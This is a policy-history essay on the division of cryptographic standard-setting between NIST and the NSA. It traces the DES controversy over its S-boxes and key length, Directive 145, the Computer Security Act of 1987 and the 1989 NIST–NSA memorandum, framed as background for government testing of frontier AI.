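# The Division of Cryptographic Authority Between NIST and the NSA, and What It Implies for Government Testing of Frontier AI

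## NIST, NSA and what a cryptographic standard does

Two agencies set the rules for the cryptography that protects the US government's computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Department of Commerce, writes the standards for ordinary federal systems. It was called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS) until 1988. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Department of Defense, sets the requirements for national security systems, roughly those that hold classified information or serve military and intelligence work. Congress put the civilian side of this division into law with the Computer Security Act of 1987. The government has since split the testing of the most capable AI models between the same two agencies.

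NSA dates from 1952. AARC's *The National Security Agency and Fourth Amendment Rights*, an online guide to a 1975 Senate investigation, describes its primary mission as gathering electronic intelligence. In practice, that means intercepting foreign communications and breaking the codes that protect them. The other half of NSA's dual mission is to protect American government communications from foreign agencies that do the same. The two jobs support each other, since people who know how ciphers fail are well placed to build one that won't. They conflict when everybody uses the same cipher. If NSA finds a flaw in it, reporting the flaw protects Americans, but keeping quiet lets NSA go on reading foreign traffic.

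### Ciphers, keys, hashes and signatures

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can unscramble it. In a well-designed cipher, the procedure can be public because only the key has to be secret. An attacker who finds no shortcut has to try every key in turn, which is called exhaustive search or brute force. Cryptographers measure a key's length in bits, the ones and zeros of a binary number. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

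Hash functions and digital signatures also come up often in the history of these standards. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length that works as a fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file changes the string completely, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same string. A digital signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The signer produces it by combining the file's hash with a private key that only the signer holds. Nobody can make the signature without that key, but anyone can check it with a matching public key, which the signer publishes.

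### What a FIPS is, and why it spreads

NIST issues its binding computer standards as Federal Information Processing Standards, or FIPS. According to NIST's *Compliance FAQs*, NIST develops a FIPS when no acceptable industry standard exists for a government need, and the Secretary of Commerce approves it. Each FIPS specifies when it is mandatory, and since 2002 federal agencies have not been able to waive a mandatory one. FIPS do not apply to national security systems. NIST publicly announces a draft, takes comments for typically 30 to 90 days, revises the draft, and sends it to the Secretary. Some FIPS specify an algorithm, while others cover the equipment around it. FIPS 140-2, for example, sets the security requirements for cryptographic modules, according to NIST's *Federal Information Processing Standards Publications*.

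A FIPS formally binds only the federal government and those who work for it, including private contractors and state agencies that run federal programmes such as Medicaid. Many other companies adopt the standards voluntarily, partly for commercial reasons. A manufacturer that has built a chip or a program to the federal standard would rather sell the same product to banks than design a second one. Encryption also requires both parties to use the same cipher, and a published government standard is easy to agree on.

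The Data Encryption Standard, or DES, set this pattern. It was meant for unclassified government data. Ruth Davis, who ran the NBS computer institute, told a workshop in 1976 that the standard would give federal agencies a uniform technique and that NBS did not intend it for universal use in the United States. By 1981 it was also a standard of ANSI, the private body that coordinates American industrial standards. NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, the agency's history of the project, calls DES the most widely used encryption algorithm in the world and reports that around 2000 the American financial industry still relied on it almost entirely.

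### NBS asks for a cipher, 1973 to 1977

NBS started its computer security project in 1972, when almost nobody outside military and intelligence organisations knew much about encryption, so Davis asked NSA to help evaluate any algorithms submitted. The two staffs were already close. Dennis Branstad, whom NBS hired in 1973 to coordinate the work, had come from NSA. NBS published a call for algorithms in May 1973 and received nothing that met its criteria. A second call, in August 1974, brought a submission from IBM, which had been working on a cipher to protect a bank's cash machines. NBS published the specification for comment in March 1975 and issued the standard as FIPS 46 in 1977.

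DES encrypts text in 64-bit blocks using a 56-bit key. It splits each block into two halves and runs sixteen rounds. In each round, it expands one half to 48 bits and combines it with 48 bits of the key by XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. It then feeds the result into eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which takes six bits and returns four. DES shuffles the 32 output bits, XORs them into the other half of the block, and swaps the halves for the next round.

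The tables are small, but the security of DES depends on them. All the other steps only move bits around or XOR them together, and an attacker can solve a cipher made only of such steps much as one solves simultaneous equations.

Outsiders could read every entry in the tables, but nobody would tell them how IBM had chosen the entries. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records, almost speaker by speaker, a workshop that NBS held in September 1976. Somebody there noticed that the tables did not look random, and Walter Tuchman, who led the design at IBM, confirmed that they were not. He said that IBM had picked the entries to make the cipher stronger, and had found when it sought export approval that it had come up with design principles that were classified. NSA had asked IBM not to disclose those principles or the attacks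 that IBM had tried against its own cipher.

Some participants objected to this. "How can we have a FIPS standard based on classified design principles?" asked Whitfield Diffie, a cryptographer at Stanford. John Scantlin, whose company Lexar was thinking of using DES for large money transfers, complained that he knew how the algorithm worked but not why. He worried about a trap door, a hidden weakness that only its designer can exploit. One participant had studied the tables and found no weakness in them, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. Tuchman denied that there was any trap door and cited 17 man-years of analysis that had found no shortcut. Most of the 42 people present accepted his explanation, though they had no way to check it.

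### The 56-bit key

The other complaint, that the key was too short, needed no inside knowledge. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 7.2 × 10¹⁶, and an attacker trying them in turn finds the right one halfway through on average. How long that takes depends on the machine. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978), a short staff report on NSA's part in DES, recorded an estimate by NBS officials that a search on their existing equipment would take 17,000 years, which works out at about 134,000 keys a second. A machine with a million special chips, each testing a million keys a second, would try every key in about 20 hours.

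Diffie and his Stanford colleague Martin Hellman thought such a machine was practical. *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (Diffie and Hellman, 1977) made the case in print, and Hellman had already made it at the workshop. He estimated that a machine of a million chips would cost about $20 million, and he argued that the cost of computation fell tenfold every five years. Tuchman put the price ten times higher, doubted that anyone could deliver the machine before 1981, and did not believe anyone would try. The National Bureau of Standards had asked an earlier workshop, in August 1976, to design a key-recovery machine, and that workshop estimated a cost of $72 million and a completion date of 1990.

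A key eight bits longer would have multiplied the search time by 256, from 20 hours to seven months. An NBS official told the September workshop that, according to Motorola, making the chip even ten percent more complex would delay it by about two years. Howard Campaigne, who chaired the mathematics group, saw no real limit on key size. Hellman attributed the short key to NSA, which he said had an interest in a weak standard and had set the length itself. The meeting concluded that 56 bits was adequate for business "at present" and that a longer key would be more secure. Hellman conceded that DES was probably the best standard then available.

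The Senate staff later confirmed part of his suspicion. They found that NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes. They also found that NSA had not tampered with the design, and that IBM had made all the decisions and agreed that the key was long enough. Most of the scientists they consulted expected DES to remain secure for at least five to ten years. I don't think this settles the question of motive, and the public could not judge it either, because the full study behind the summary was classified.

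The search became practical in stages. In 1997 a large network of computers found a DES key in about five months. A second network took 39 days in early 1998. Diffie (1998) pointed out that this was a bigger improvement than it looked, because the first network found its key after searching a quarter of the possible keys, while the second had to search 85 percent. That July the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, entered the same contest with a purpose-built machine. EFF reported that the machine took less than a year and less than $250,000 to build, and that it found the key in 56 hours, testing more than 88 billion keys a second. EFF had some luck, since 56 hours at that speed covers only about a quarter of the keys. The average search would take between four and five days.

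Hellman was right that the price of searching every DES key would fall, but his numbers were too bold. Searching them all in a day would have taken about nine copies of EFF's machine, which at full price would have cost around $2.3 million in 1998. If his $20 million figure and his tenfold fall every five years had both been correct, the price by then would have been under $1,000. The public record is thin on when NSA could first do such a search. O'Reilly's press release for the book on the machine, *"Cracking DES" Shows How the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Machine Beat Government Encryption* (1998), called it the first *unclassified* hardware of its kind. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Legacy of DES*, recalls that by the mid-1990s it was widely believed that NSA could already break DES by trying every key.

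### What the tables were for

The S-boxes, the substitution tables in DES, turned out to strengthen the cipher. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new method of attack, differential cryptanalysis, and DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the tables at IBM, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the IBM team had known of the method by 1974 and had designed the tables to resist it.

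The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt two texts that differ in a known way, and follows the difference through the cipher. The key is combined with each text by XOR, so the same key bits cancel when the attacker compares the two. The difference entering an S-box, one of the cipher's lookup tables, therefore does not depend on the key. The difference coming out can only be predicted with some probability. For any given input difference there are 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 conceivable output differences, so a perfectly even table would give two pairs to each. Real tables are less even. In the first S-box of DES, one input difference leads to the same output difference for eight pairs out of 32. An attacker can use likely outcomes like this to predict the difference through round after round. When a pair of messages follows the predicted path, the output reveals information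 about the key.

IBM's rules made the attacker's guesses unlikely to be right. No output difference could come from more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each table in play cut the attacker's chances to a quarter or less, and further rules forced more tables into play. The best remaining path passes through three neighbouring tables every second round and succeeds with probability 35/8192, about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir needed it to hold for twelve rounds, or six times in a row, which has a probability of about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. They estimated that the attack would need roughly 10¹⁴ chosen messages. The attacker would have to get the victim to encrypt all of them, which is more than a million gigabytes of text. Trying every key takes more operations, but the attacker can do them on their own computers.

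Coppersmith explained the long silence by saying that publishing the rules would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries. This shows the dual mission, since the same knowledge that strengthened DES was worth keeping from everyone whose cipher lacked the protection, including American companies.

He was defending his own work, and his account of why IBM kept quiet rests on his word. But anyone can test the strength of the tables against the rules he printed, and outsiders had worked out several of those rules before he published them. He also acknowledged that, as far as he remembered, the team had not used a stricter rule that would have better resisted linear cryptanalysis, an attack that had just appeared when he wrote. He still judged that attack harder to carry out than a plain key search.

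It is harder to establish how much of the credit belongs to NSA. Coppersmith gives it to IBM. According to NIST's history, NSA recommended several changes, after which IBM altered the S-boxes to improve security, and Tuchman told a workshop that he made the change to meet a requirement he had not known before. At the least, NSA examined the S-boxes, knew what they protected against and let the protection stand. It also argued for the shorter key. The resulting cipher was unusually resistant to an attack that was then secret, but its key was short enough to make it vulnerable to someone trying every key. Critics in 1976 suspected both the S-boxes and the key, and were right only about the key. NSA had vouched for the whole algorithm, so its assurance could not help them tell which suspicion was correct. It took about fourteen years of outside research to clear the S-boxes, and a machine built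 by a civil liberties group to settle the argument about the key.

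## How Congress split the authority, 1984 to 1988

Before 1984, NSA and NBS mostly handled separate kinds of information. The Defense Department, which includes NSA, wrote computer security standards for classified information. NBS wrote them for unclassified information under the Brooks Act, a 1965 law on the government's computers. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described this arrangement in 1985, after President Reagan had changed it.

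### Directive 145

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), on 17 September 1984. The directive begins by warning that foreign governments, terrorists and criminals could tap computers and communications. It adds that unclassified facts can reveal secrets when enough of them are collected, which would mean that protecting classified files alone is not enough.

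The directive therefore also covered "sensitive, but unclassified" information, meaning government information whose loss could harm national security, but it did not list which information qualified. Agencies had to protect such information in proportion to the threat and the likely damage, and the government was to encourage private companies to protect their own sensitive data.

The national security adviser chaired a Steering Group of cabinet members that oversaw the new system. A committee below it had 22 voting members, 12 of them from defence and intelligence agencies, according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's report on the bill, *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). The Secretary of Defense carried out the policies, and the NSA Director acted for him as "national manager", with authority to "review and approve all standards, techniques, systems and equipments"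 for security. NBS could still publish FIPS on computer security, but only with the Steering Group's approval. The NSA Director was the group's executive secretary, but the Secretary of Commerce, who oversaw NBS, had no seat on it.

NSA had wanted this outcome. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that opposed NSA's role, obtained an internal NSA memo in which a special assistant to the Director wrote that NSA had "engineered" the directive and removed NBS from the field. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a short history of the law, quotes the passage. This was a slight exaggeration, since NBS still issued standards and NSA could examine another agency's computers only if the head of that agency agreed.

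The directive also left existing law in force, so civilian agencies could receive conflicting instructions from the new committee and the Department of Commerce. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step towards a common policy, but a GAO lawyer told Congress he doubted that anyone could say what an agency should do if that happened.

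### The Poindexter policy

Two years later John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, greatly expanded the category of sensitive information. His *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government Telecommunications* (1986), dated 29 October, covered information whose loss could harm national security "or other Federal Government interests". Those interests included economic, human, financial, industrial, agricultural, technological and law enforcement information, along with personal and commercial data that citizens had given the government. Raymond Kammer, the deputy director of NBS, told Congress that the definition covered all data "that anyone would spend money on".

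The policy applied to federal contractors as well as agencies, but it gave NSA less power than its critics feared. The head of each agency decided which of its information was sensitive, based partly on NSA's advice about what adversaries wanted, and NSA helped assess the threat when an agency asked. EPIC describes the policy as extending NSA's authority to computers outside the government, but the text does not go that far.

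Companies that sold access to databases still had reason to worry. Two weeks after Poindexter signed the policy, Diane Fountaine, who ran the Pentagon's information systems directorate, told the Information Industry Association that the government was certainly going to protect information and that the only question was where to apply the controls (Physics Today, 1987). Jack Simpson was president of Mead Data Central, which ran the LEXIS and NEXIS legal and news databases. He recalled members asking how they could turn customers away and how anyone could expect them to police their own systems. He later told Congress that no "magical transformation" occurs when somebody enters an unclassified document into a computer.

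Sandra Peterson of Yale, testifying for the American Library Association's documents librarians, also objected that the definition was too broad because it covered much of what the government collects and publishes, according to Free Government Information, a website on public access to government documents. The American Civil Liberties Union argued that existing laws already protected classified information and trade secrets. Its witness, Jerry Berman, added that the NSA had no public charter, so a citizen would have no way to overturn a decision to restrict information. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) feared that engineers would lose access to unclassified research that American industry needed.

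Representative Jack Brooks, the author of the Brooks Act, complained that NSA had "a propensity and a tendency to classify everything". Dan Glickman, who chaired the House subcommittee on the subject, objected to how the White House had made the policy. An agency has to publish a regulation and take comments on it, but a president can avoid both by calling the same document a national security directive. The inspector general of the health department, the largest civilian agency, testified that he had not seen Directive 145 and had played no part in it. A former Treasury official replied that the drafters had invited every agency to their meetings.

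Most of these complaints were about what NSA might do. An NBS official said in 1985 that the directive had done little harm to the bureau's work, and Kammer said in 1987 that the two agencies had "worked well together". The banks, however, were objecting to NSA's earlier announcement that after 1988 it would not recertify DES, the cipher they relied on. Geoffrey Turner of BankAmerica testified that the announcement had slowed the adoption of encryption in finance.

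On 16 March 1987 Frank Carlucci, who had succeeded Poindexter, withdrew the 1986 policy after negotiating with the House committees. Directive 145 stayed in force, as Physics Today pointed out that May. Another national security adviser could have used it to issue a similar policy, so a law was still needed.

### The case against the bill

Glickman had introduced a narrower bill on computer security training in June 1985. *Update on Computer Security Legislation*, an internal CIA memo, described NSA's strategy as delaying that bill in the hope that Congress would run out of time. The House took up the bill at the end of its 1986 session, under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The bill fell short, and Congress ran out of time to pass it. Glickman introduced a broader bill, H.R. 145, in January 1987.

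His committee had good evidence that civilian computers were badly protected. GAO had surveyed 25 systems in 17 agencies and found all of them vulnerable. Only five had at least one safeguard of each basic kind (physical, technical and administrative), and only two gave their staff adequate training. A later GAO review of nine systems under development found that eight of the nine agencies had done no risk analysis. Directive 145 was mainly about hostile intelligence services, but the witnesses on computer crime described fraud by an agency's own employees, many of whom their managers thought well of, and knowledge of foreign codebreakers does not help much against that kind of fraud.

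The NSA argued mainly that the bill would duplicate its work. Lieutenant General William Odom, the NSA Director, testified in February 1987 that the government would end up with one programme to secure computers for civilian agencies and another for the Defense Department. Donald Latham, the assistant secretary of defense who chaired the committee under Directive 145, agreed. He also denied that the military was in control, on the grounds that the Steering Group at the top consisted of civilians from the cabinet.

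The debate also concerned the agencies' skill. Latham and two colleagues had told Congress in 1985 that the government's data was at high risk and that NSA had the experience to protect it. Even Kammer, who supported the bill, conceded that NSA had technical skills NBS lacked and was unlikely to acquire. David Pronko, whose company sold encryption devices to military and private customers, found NSA more methodical and called NBS's approach "laissez faire". These arguments imply that civilian standards would give weaker protection, though none of the witnesses the committee quoted said so outright.

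The Congressional Budget Office put the cost to NBS at $4 million to $5 million a year. It estimated that planning and training across the government would cost another $20 million to $25 million in 1988 and somewhat less in later years. Most of the money would therefore go to work that agencies had neglected, and little to duplicating NSA's work. The estimate was low partly because it assumed NBS would get help from the Defense Department's computer security centre, which NSA ran.

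The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology accepted that duplication would be wasteful, so it wanted NBS to draw on NSA's work instead of starting again. It left the existing rules for classified systems alone. It refused to give NSA the final decision on civilian standards because it was concerned about the perception that the committee set up under Directive 145 favoured military and intelligence agencies. Kammer thought the bill would prevent conflict between the two agencies by making clear who decided. GAO also supported the bill, noting that it let NBS use NSA's expertise while leaving final responsibility with a civilian agency.

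By May the administration had changed its position. James Miller, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), wrote that it would support a bill on those lines that treated NSA's guidelines as advice NBS could review. The committee approved H.R. 145 by a unanimous voice vote on 20 May 1987. The House passed it in June and the Senate in December, and Reagan signed it on 8 January 1988. Kenneth Allen of the Information Industry Association called it "a tremendous step forward", though one that did not meet all of the industry's concerns (Agres, *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules*, 1988).

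### What the Act requires

The *Computer Security Act of 1987* made NBS responsible for writing the rules that protect sensitive information on federal computers, including those that contractors run for the government. The protection had to be cost-effective.

The Act's definition of sensitive information is nearly as broad as Poindexter's. It covers any unclassified information whose loss, misuse or alteration could harm the national interest, federal programmes or personal privacy. The IEEE's witness complained about its breadth too. But the label has different consequences under the Act. It obliges an agency to protect the computer that holds the information, but is no reason to keep the information secret. The Act expressly creates no power to withhold documents under the Freedom of Information Act, or to restrict information that is privately owned or already public. The committee wrote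 that this rule covered databases such as LEXIS and NEXIS.

**National security systems.** NBS's standards do not apply to computers used for intelligence, for code work related to national security, for commanding military forces or as part of a weapon, or to other systems that directly serve a military or intelligence mission. They do cover routine administration, such as an unclassified Pentagon payroll system. The Act separately excludes any computer that is always run under the rules for classified information, even when it holds only unclassified files. The committee saw no point in imposing a second, less strict set of rules on such a computer.

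The committee wrote that the bill cancelled Directive 145's authority over unclassified systems. The rest of the directive stayed in force until the White House replaced it with National Security Directive 42, which kept the post of national manager. Congress replaced the Act in 2002.

NBS must draw on NSA's technical guidelines for computer security, but only "to the extent that" NBS finds them consistent with the needs of civilian systems. The committee explained that NBS should treat the guidelines as advice and could write a different standard where that would serve civilian agencies better. But another clause requires NBS to coordinate closely with NSA and other agencies, and to make its security standards compatible with those for classified information as far as feasible. So NBS can depart from NSA's advice, but it needs a reason to do so.

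The Secretary of Commerce decides whether to make a standard "compulsory and binding" on federal agencies, and can do so as far as necessary to improve their efficiency, security or privacy. An agency may adopt stricter rules of its own. Under the 1987 Act, it could also get a waiver if compliance would harm its mission or cost it a great deal without saving the government as much elsewhere. The Secretary could let agency heads grant these waivers, but had to report each one to Congress and publish it.

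The committee expected the standards to strongly influence private companies. It told NBS to consider how the standards would affect American computer manufacturers' ability to compete abroad, which an intelligence agency would not normally have to consider.

The Act creates a Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board with a chairman and twelve other members, all appointed by the Secretary. Four members come from the computer and telecommunications industry, four are outside experts who do not work for equipment makers, and four are federal officials, including at least one from NSA. The board looks for emerging problems, advises NBS and the Secretary, and reports its findings to OMB, the NSA Director and Congress, but it has no vote on standards. BankAmerica's security manager welcomed the board as a formal way for companies to raise issues such as encryption.

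Each agency had six months to identify its sensitive computer systems and a year to write a security plan for each one. It had to send the plans to NBS and NSA for comment, which let NSA go on examining how civilian agencies protected their computers. OMB, not NSA, could reject a plan. NIST and NSA's computer security centre later published a joint report on the review of these plans (NIST, 1990). Agencies also had to give regular security training to every employee who managed, used or operated a federal computer system, following guidelines from NBS and regulations from the government's personnel office.

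### The President's veto

The President may disapprove or change a standard if he decides that doing so is in the public interest, and the Secretary of Commerce must then withdraw or change it immediately. The President cannot delegate this power. The Act requires that his decision be reported promptly to one committee in each house of Congress and published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal.

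The report of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology restated the President's power to reverse Commerce standards without explaining it. The nearest thing to an explanation is Miller's letter, which the committee printed in full. He wrote that agencies could still ask the President to review a Commerce standard that seemed contrary to the public interest, including national security. The veto thus gave NSA and the Pentagon a way to appeal. It also preserved part of the President's role under the Brooks Act, which had only allowed the Secretary to recommend uniform standards to the President. The 1987 Act let the Secretary set the standards and the President reverse them.

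The ban on delegation was probably a response to Directive 145, which Reagan had used to give the Steering Group and the NSA Director the power to approve security standards. If a president could delegate the veto, he could give it to the NSA Director in the same way, and NSA would regain the control Congress had just taken from it. The notice requirement fits Glickman's complaint that a president could use a directive to make policy without telling Congress or the public. Both explanations are inferences from the text and its history, but it is hard to see what else these conditions were for.

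### From draft to binding rule

Suppose that NIST, as NBS became in 1988, wants a new standard for encrypting tax records. Under the 1987 Act it would go through these steps:

1. NIST's staff look for NSA guidelines on the subject and use the parts they consider suitable for civilian agencies. They also consult NSA, the Defense and Energy Departments, OMB and other agencies. All of these may advise, but none may stop the draft.
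2. NIST publishes the draft for comment under its usual procedure. Companies, cryptographers and the advisory board can point out problems, and NIST decides what to change.
3. NIST sends the finished standard to the Secretary of Commerce and recommends how far to make it binding.
4. The Secretary issues the standard and decides whether agencies have to follow it. If the Secretary leaves it voluntary, it never becomes a binding rule.
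5. The President may disapprove or change the standard, but only personally and in public.
6. An agency that cannot comply asks for a waiver. The others have to follow the standard.

NSA can advise at almost every stage but has no power to stop the standard, so it has to persuade NIST, the Secretary or the President. An appeal to the President is conspicuous, and he has to take responsibility for the result in his own name. Persuading NIST is much easier, because its staff can accept NSA's advice while drafting the standard, and the Act does not require them to disclose what NSA told them. They also have less expertise than NSA to judge that advice. The Act said little about how the two agencies should work together during drafting, and their directors settled that between themselves in the 1989 memorandum.

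## The 1989 memorandum of understanding

Fourteen months after the 1987 Act became law, the directors of NIST and NSA signed an agreement on how to carry it out. Vice Admiral William Studeman signed for NSA on 23 March 1989, and Raymond Kammer, NIST's acting director, signed a day later, according to Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* (1996), which reprints the agreement. Kammer had supported the bill in 1987 partly because it made clear which agency would make decisions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Commerce Department to Protect Sensitive Information* described the agreement as a step to protect sensitive information on thousands of federal computers, but the campaign group EPIC holds that it "purported to transfer back" to NSA the authority that Congress had given NIST.

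The memorandum settled what NIST's staff would do in the months or years before a standard reached the Secretary of Commerce, even though it could not change the Act. Neither cabinet secretary signed it, and either agency could end it on six months' written notice.

### What each agency promised

Some of NIST's promises only repeat the Act, such as the one to draw on NSA's technical guidelines where they suited civilian systems, but others go further. The most important for cryptography is NIST's promise to request NSA's assistance on "all matters related to cryptographic algorithms and cryptographic techniques", from research through to endorsement. Under the Act, NIST had to coordinate closely with NSA but could judge how much help it wanted with each project. Under the memorandum, NSA would hear about every NIST cryptographic project from the research stage onward, although NIST would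 not have to accept NSA's advice.

NIST also agreed to recognise NSA's ratings of "trusted systems" without evaluating the systems itself. These were computer systems, many of them commercial, that NSA had tested and graded on how reliably they controlled access to information. For telecommunications security, NIST would draw on NSA's expertise and products "to the greatest extent possible". The Act had reserved a seat for NSA on the new advisory board, and the memorandum also let the NSA Director nominate who filled it.

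In return, NSA promised technical guidelines, research, and help with cryptography whenever NIST asked. It would still set standards for the military and intelligence systems that the Act excluded. At the request of the agency or contractor running a federal information system, NSA would also assess the threat to that system from hostile intelligence services and recommend products to counter it. The memorandum did not require these requests to go through NIST.

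The two agencies would jointly review the security plans that the Act required other agencies to submit. They would also exchange annual work plans for all their research on protecting unclassified systems, with updates every quarter.

Congress had already turned down a stronger version of this arrangement. *Information Security and Privacy in Network Environments*, a 1994 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical subjects, reprints the House Committee on Government Operations' account. While considering the bill, the committee received proposals to have NSA write the technical guidelines and to force NBS to use them. It objected that NBS would then be responsible for the standards programme only "on the surface", because nearly all of the programme was technical work. The memorandum did not fully revive those proposals, since it never made NSA's guidelines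 binding. But it gave NSA influence over the programme in another way, through a committee that met before anyone outside government knew what NIST was planning.

### The Technical Working Group

That committee, the Technical Working Group, had six members, all federal employees. NIST and the NSA each picked three. The group could bring in people from other agencies when it needed them. The NSA Director told Congress in 1994 that the FBI, which had not signed the memorandum, often took part.

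The procedure works like this:

1. A deputy director of either agency refers an issue to the group, or the group raises one itself with a deputy's approval. After a referral, the group has 14 days to respond with a progress report and a plan for any further analysis.
2. Whether or not anyone has referred it, the group reviews every technical security technique "to be developed" for protecting sensitive information on federal computers. It does so before public disclosure, and it checks that the technique is consistent with national security.
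3. If NIST and NSA cannot settle an issue within 60 days, either of them may take it to the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary of Commerce.
4. The issue may then go to the President through the National Security Council (NSC), the body of senior officials that advises him on defence and foreign policy.
5. Until somebody resolves the issue, neither agency may act on it.

The memorandum sets no deadline for the Secretaries or the President. It gives nobody a casting vote if the group splits three to three, and it doesn't require anyone to tell Congress about the dispute.

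Suppose that NIST drafts a new cipher for tax records and, before the public knows about it, NSA's three members oppose it because foreign governments could use it to hide their messages. NIST's three members can argue with them but can't outvote them. The draft is already on hold, so NSA doesn't have to do anything when the 60 days are up. NIST has to change the draft, drop it, or ask the Secretary of Commerce to take the matter up with the Secretary of Defense. If the two Secretaries disagree, the President may have to decide about a cipher that no outside cryptographer has examined.

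Under the Act, NIST could have rejected the same objection and gone ahead, leaving NSA to appeal to the President.

| | Under the 1987 Act | Under the 1989 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of NSA's objection | NIST considers it and may reject it | Work on the issue stops until somebody settles it |
| When outsiders see the proposal | When NIST publishes the draft | Only after the group's review |
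| If nobody above NIST intervenes | The draft goes ahead | The draft waits |
| The President's part | He must disapprove personally, with notice to Congress and the public | He may settle the issue through the NSC, with no notice required |

The third row matters most. A cabinet secretary has little reason to quarrel with the Pentagon over a cipher, so most disputes would probably end at the first stage, where the memorandum favours whichever agency prefers inaction.

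NSA wanted the review so early because it was concerned that techniques NIST considered for civilian computers could thwart law enforcement and intelligence work. Its reviewers told OTA that the Act had overlooked this possibility, and that NIST needed to understand the risk before it proposed a standard "and the damage was done". Clinton Brooks, a special assistant to the NSA Director, added that if NSA waited for NIST to announce a proposal, the technology would already be "out".

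Brooks had a point, because foreign cryptographers would still know how a cipher works after a president withdrew the standard. That is a good argument for telling NSA early, but it doesn't justify freezing NIST's work indefinitely over a disagreement or keeping the disagreement from Congress.

### GAO's objections and the agencies' answers

GAO took its concerns to a House subcommittee on 4 May 1989, less than six weeks after the signing. In his testimony, *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum* (1989), Milton Socolar, an assistant to GAO's head, accepted that the memorandum did not legally bind the Secretary of Commerce. He still expected it to define the relationship between the two agencies, and he thought NIST had given NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended. Kammer and Studeman answered his four objections in a joint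 letter to the House Committee on Government Operations on 22 December 1989. OTA reprints both the letter and the memorandum.

Socolar objected mainly to the Working Group. He said the memorandum seemed to give NSA a way to appeal to the President against a proposed NIST standard. The President could then block the standard before the Secretary issued it, and Congress would not get the notice the Act required.

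NIST had already told GAO that this was a misreading. The clause covers techniques "to be developed", which NIST took to mean planned research in new areas, so the group would have no say over finished standards or guidelines. The wording supports NIST. But Socolar replied that the reading made little difference, because NSA could still cause a long delay to a project that NIST thought worthwhile, and Commerce would have to appeal to the President whatever its own view was. I think he was right, since a cipher that NIST can't research will never become a NIST standard.

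The December letter also narrowed the clause by limiting appeals to cases where public work on a standard could seriously harm national security. Kammer and Studeman denied that the procedure gave NSA a veto. They explained that NIST normally involved the public years before it issued a standard, so the agencies had to identify such problems before that work began. They compared the procedure to Commerce's talks with OMB about research funding, which can also end a project. They promised that the NSC's staff would play no part in setting standards.

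These limits would protect NIST's work on passwords or staff training but give little protection to its work on ciphers, because the letter named cryptography as the main example of a subject that could harm national security. The letter also stated that Commerce would "under no circumstances" consider an action that might do such harm while a technical issue was unresolved. That comes close to conceding Socolar's point, because Commerce had promised in writing to act much as if NSA had a veto, even though it would not have a formal one.

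The other three objections concerned what the memorandum left out. Socolar noticed that it listed research on cryptography and other security techniques among NSA's tasks but assigned none to NIST. He worried that NIST would do less than the Act intended. The agencies answered that the Act already authorized NIST to do research, and that they had listed only activities in which the two agencies interacted.

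That was a fair answer legally, but NIST had little money to exercise the power. OTA reports that Congress appropriated $1.0 million for NIST's computer security work in fiscal 1988 and $2.7 million in 1989, when the staff grew from 17 to 33. Even the larger sum was well below the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of what the Act would cost the bureau. From 1990, other agencies, mainly the Defense Department, supplied 30 to 40 percent of the programme's funding.

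Socolar also objected to NIST's promise to accept NSA's ratings of trusted systems, since it could mean that NIST would stop evaluating sensitive systems itself. The agencies had a stronger case on this point, because Senator William Roth had told the Senate in 1987 that some manufacturers feared having to pass two sets of tests, and that NBS had assured him they wouldn't have to. The letter added that the promise did not make NSA's criteria compulsory for civilian systems.

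Even so, the Act let agencies use stricter standards only if those standards included everything the Secretary had made compulsory. Under the memorandum, NIST would not check whether a system with an NSA rating met that condition.

Finally, Socolar did not see how NSA's threat assessments fitted with NIST's duty under the Act to study the weaknesses of civilian computers. Kammer and Studeman replied that "hostile intelligence" meant foreign exploitation, which NSA knew far more about, and that NIST would go on studying weaknesses in general. Private witnesses feared that NSA might use the programme to extend its electronic surveillance. Kammer and Studeman wrote that NIST ran the programme and that the programme only developed standards.

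The letter did not change the memorandum's text, so the 60-day period, the standstill and the route to the President all remained. The agencies attached it to the memorandum so that their successors would read the two documents together, which partly met Socolar's request that they put their explanations into the text. The letter also put NSA on record that its role in civilian systems was "solely" to offer expertise "for NIST to use as it sees fit".

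At a meeting on 3 January 1990, the committee's staff told Commerce that the Working Group served only to delay NIST, and that it had taken up matters with no particular connection to national security. They wanted NIST to judge whether systems with NSA ratings were worth their cost to civilian agencies. They also wanted NSA to go through NIST before it answered an agency's request for a threat assessment.

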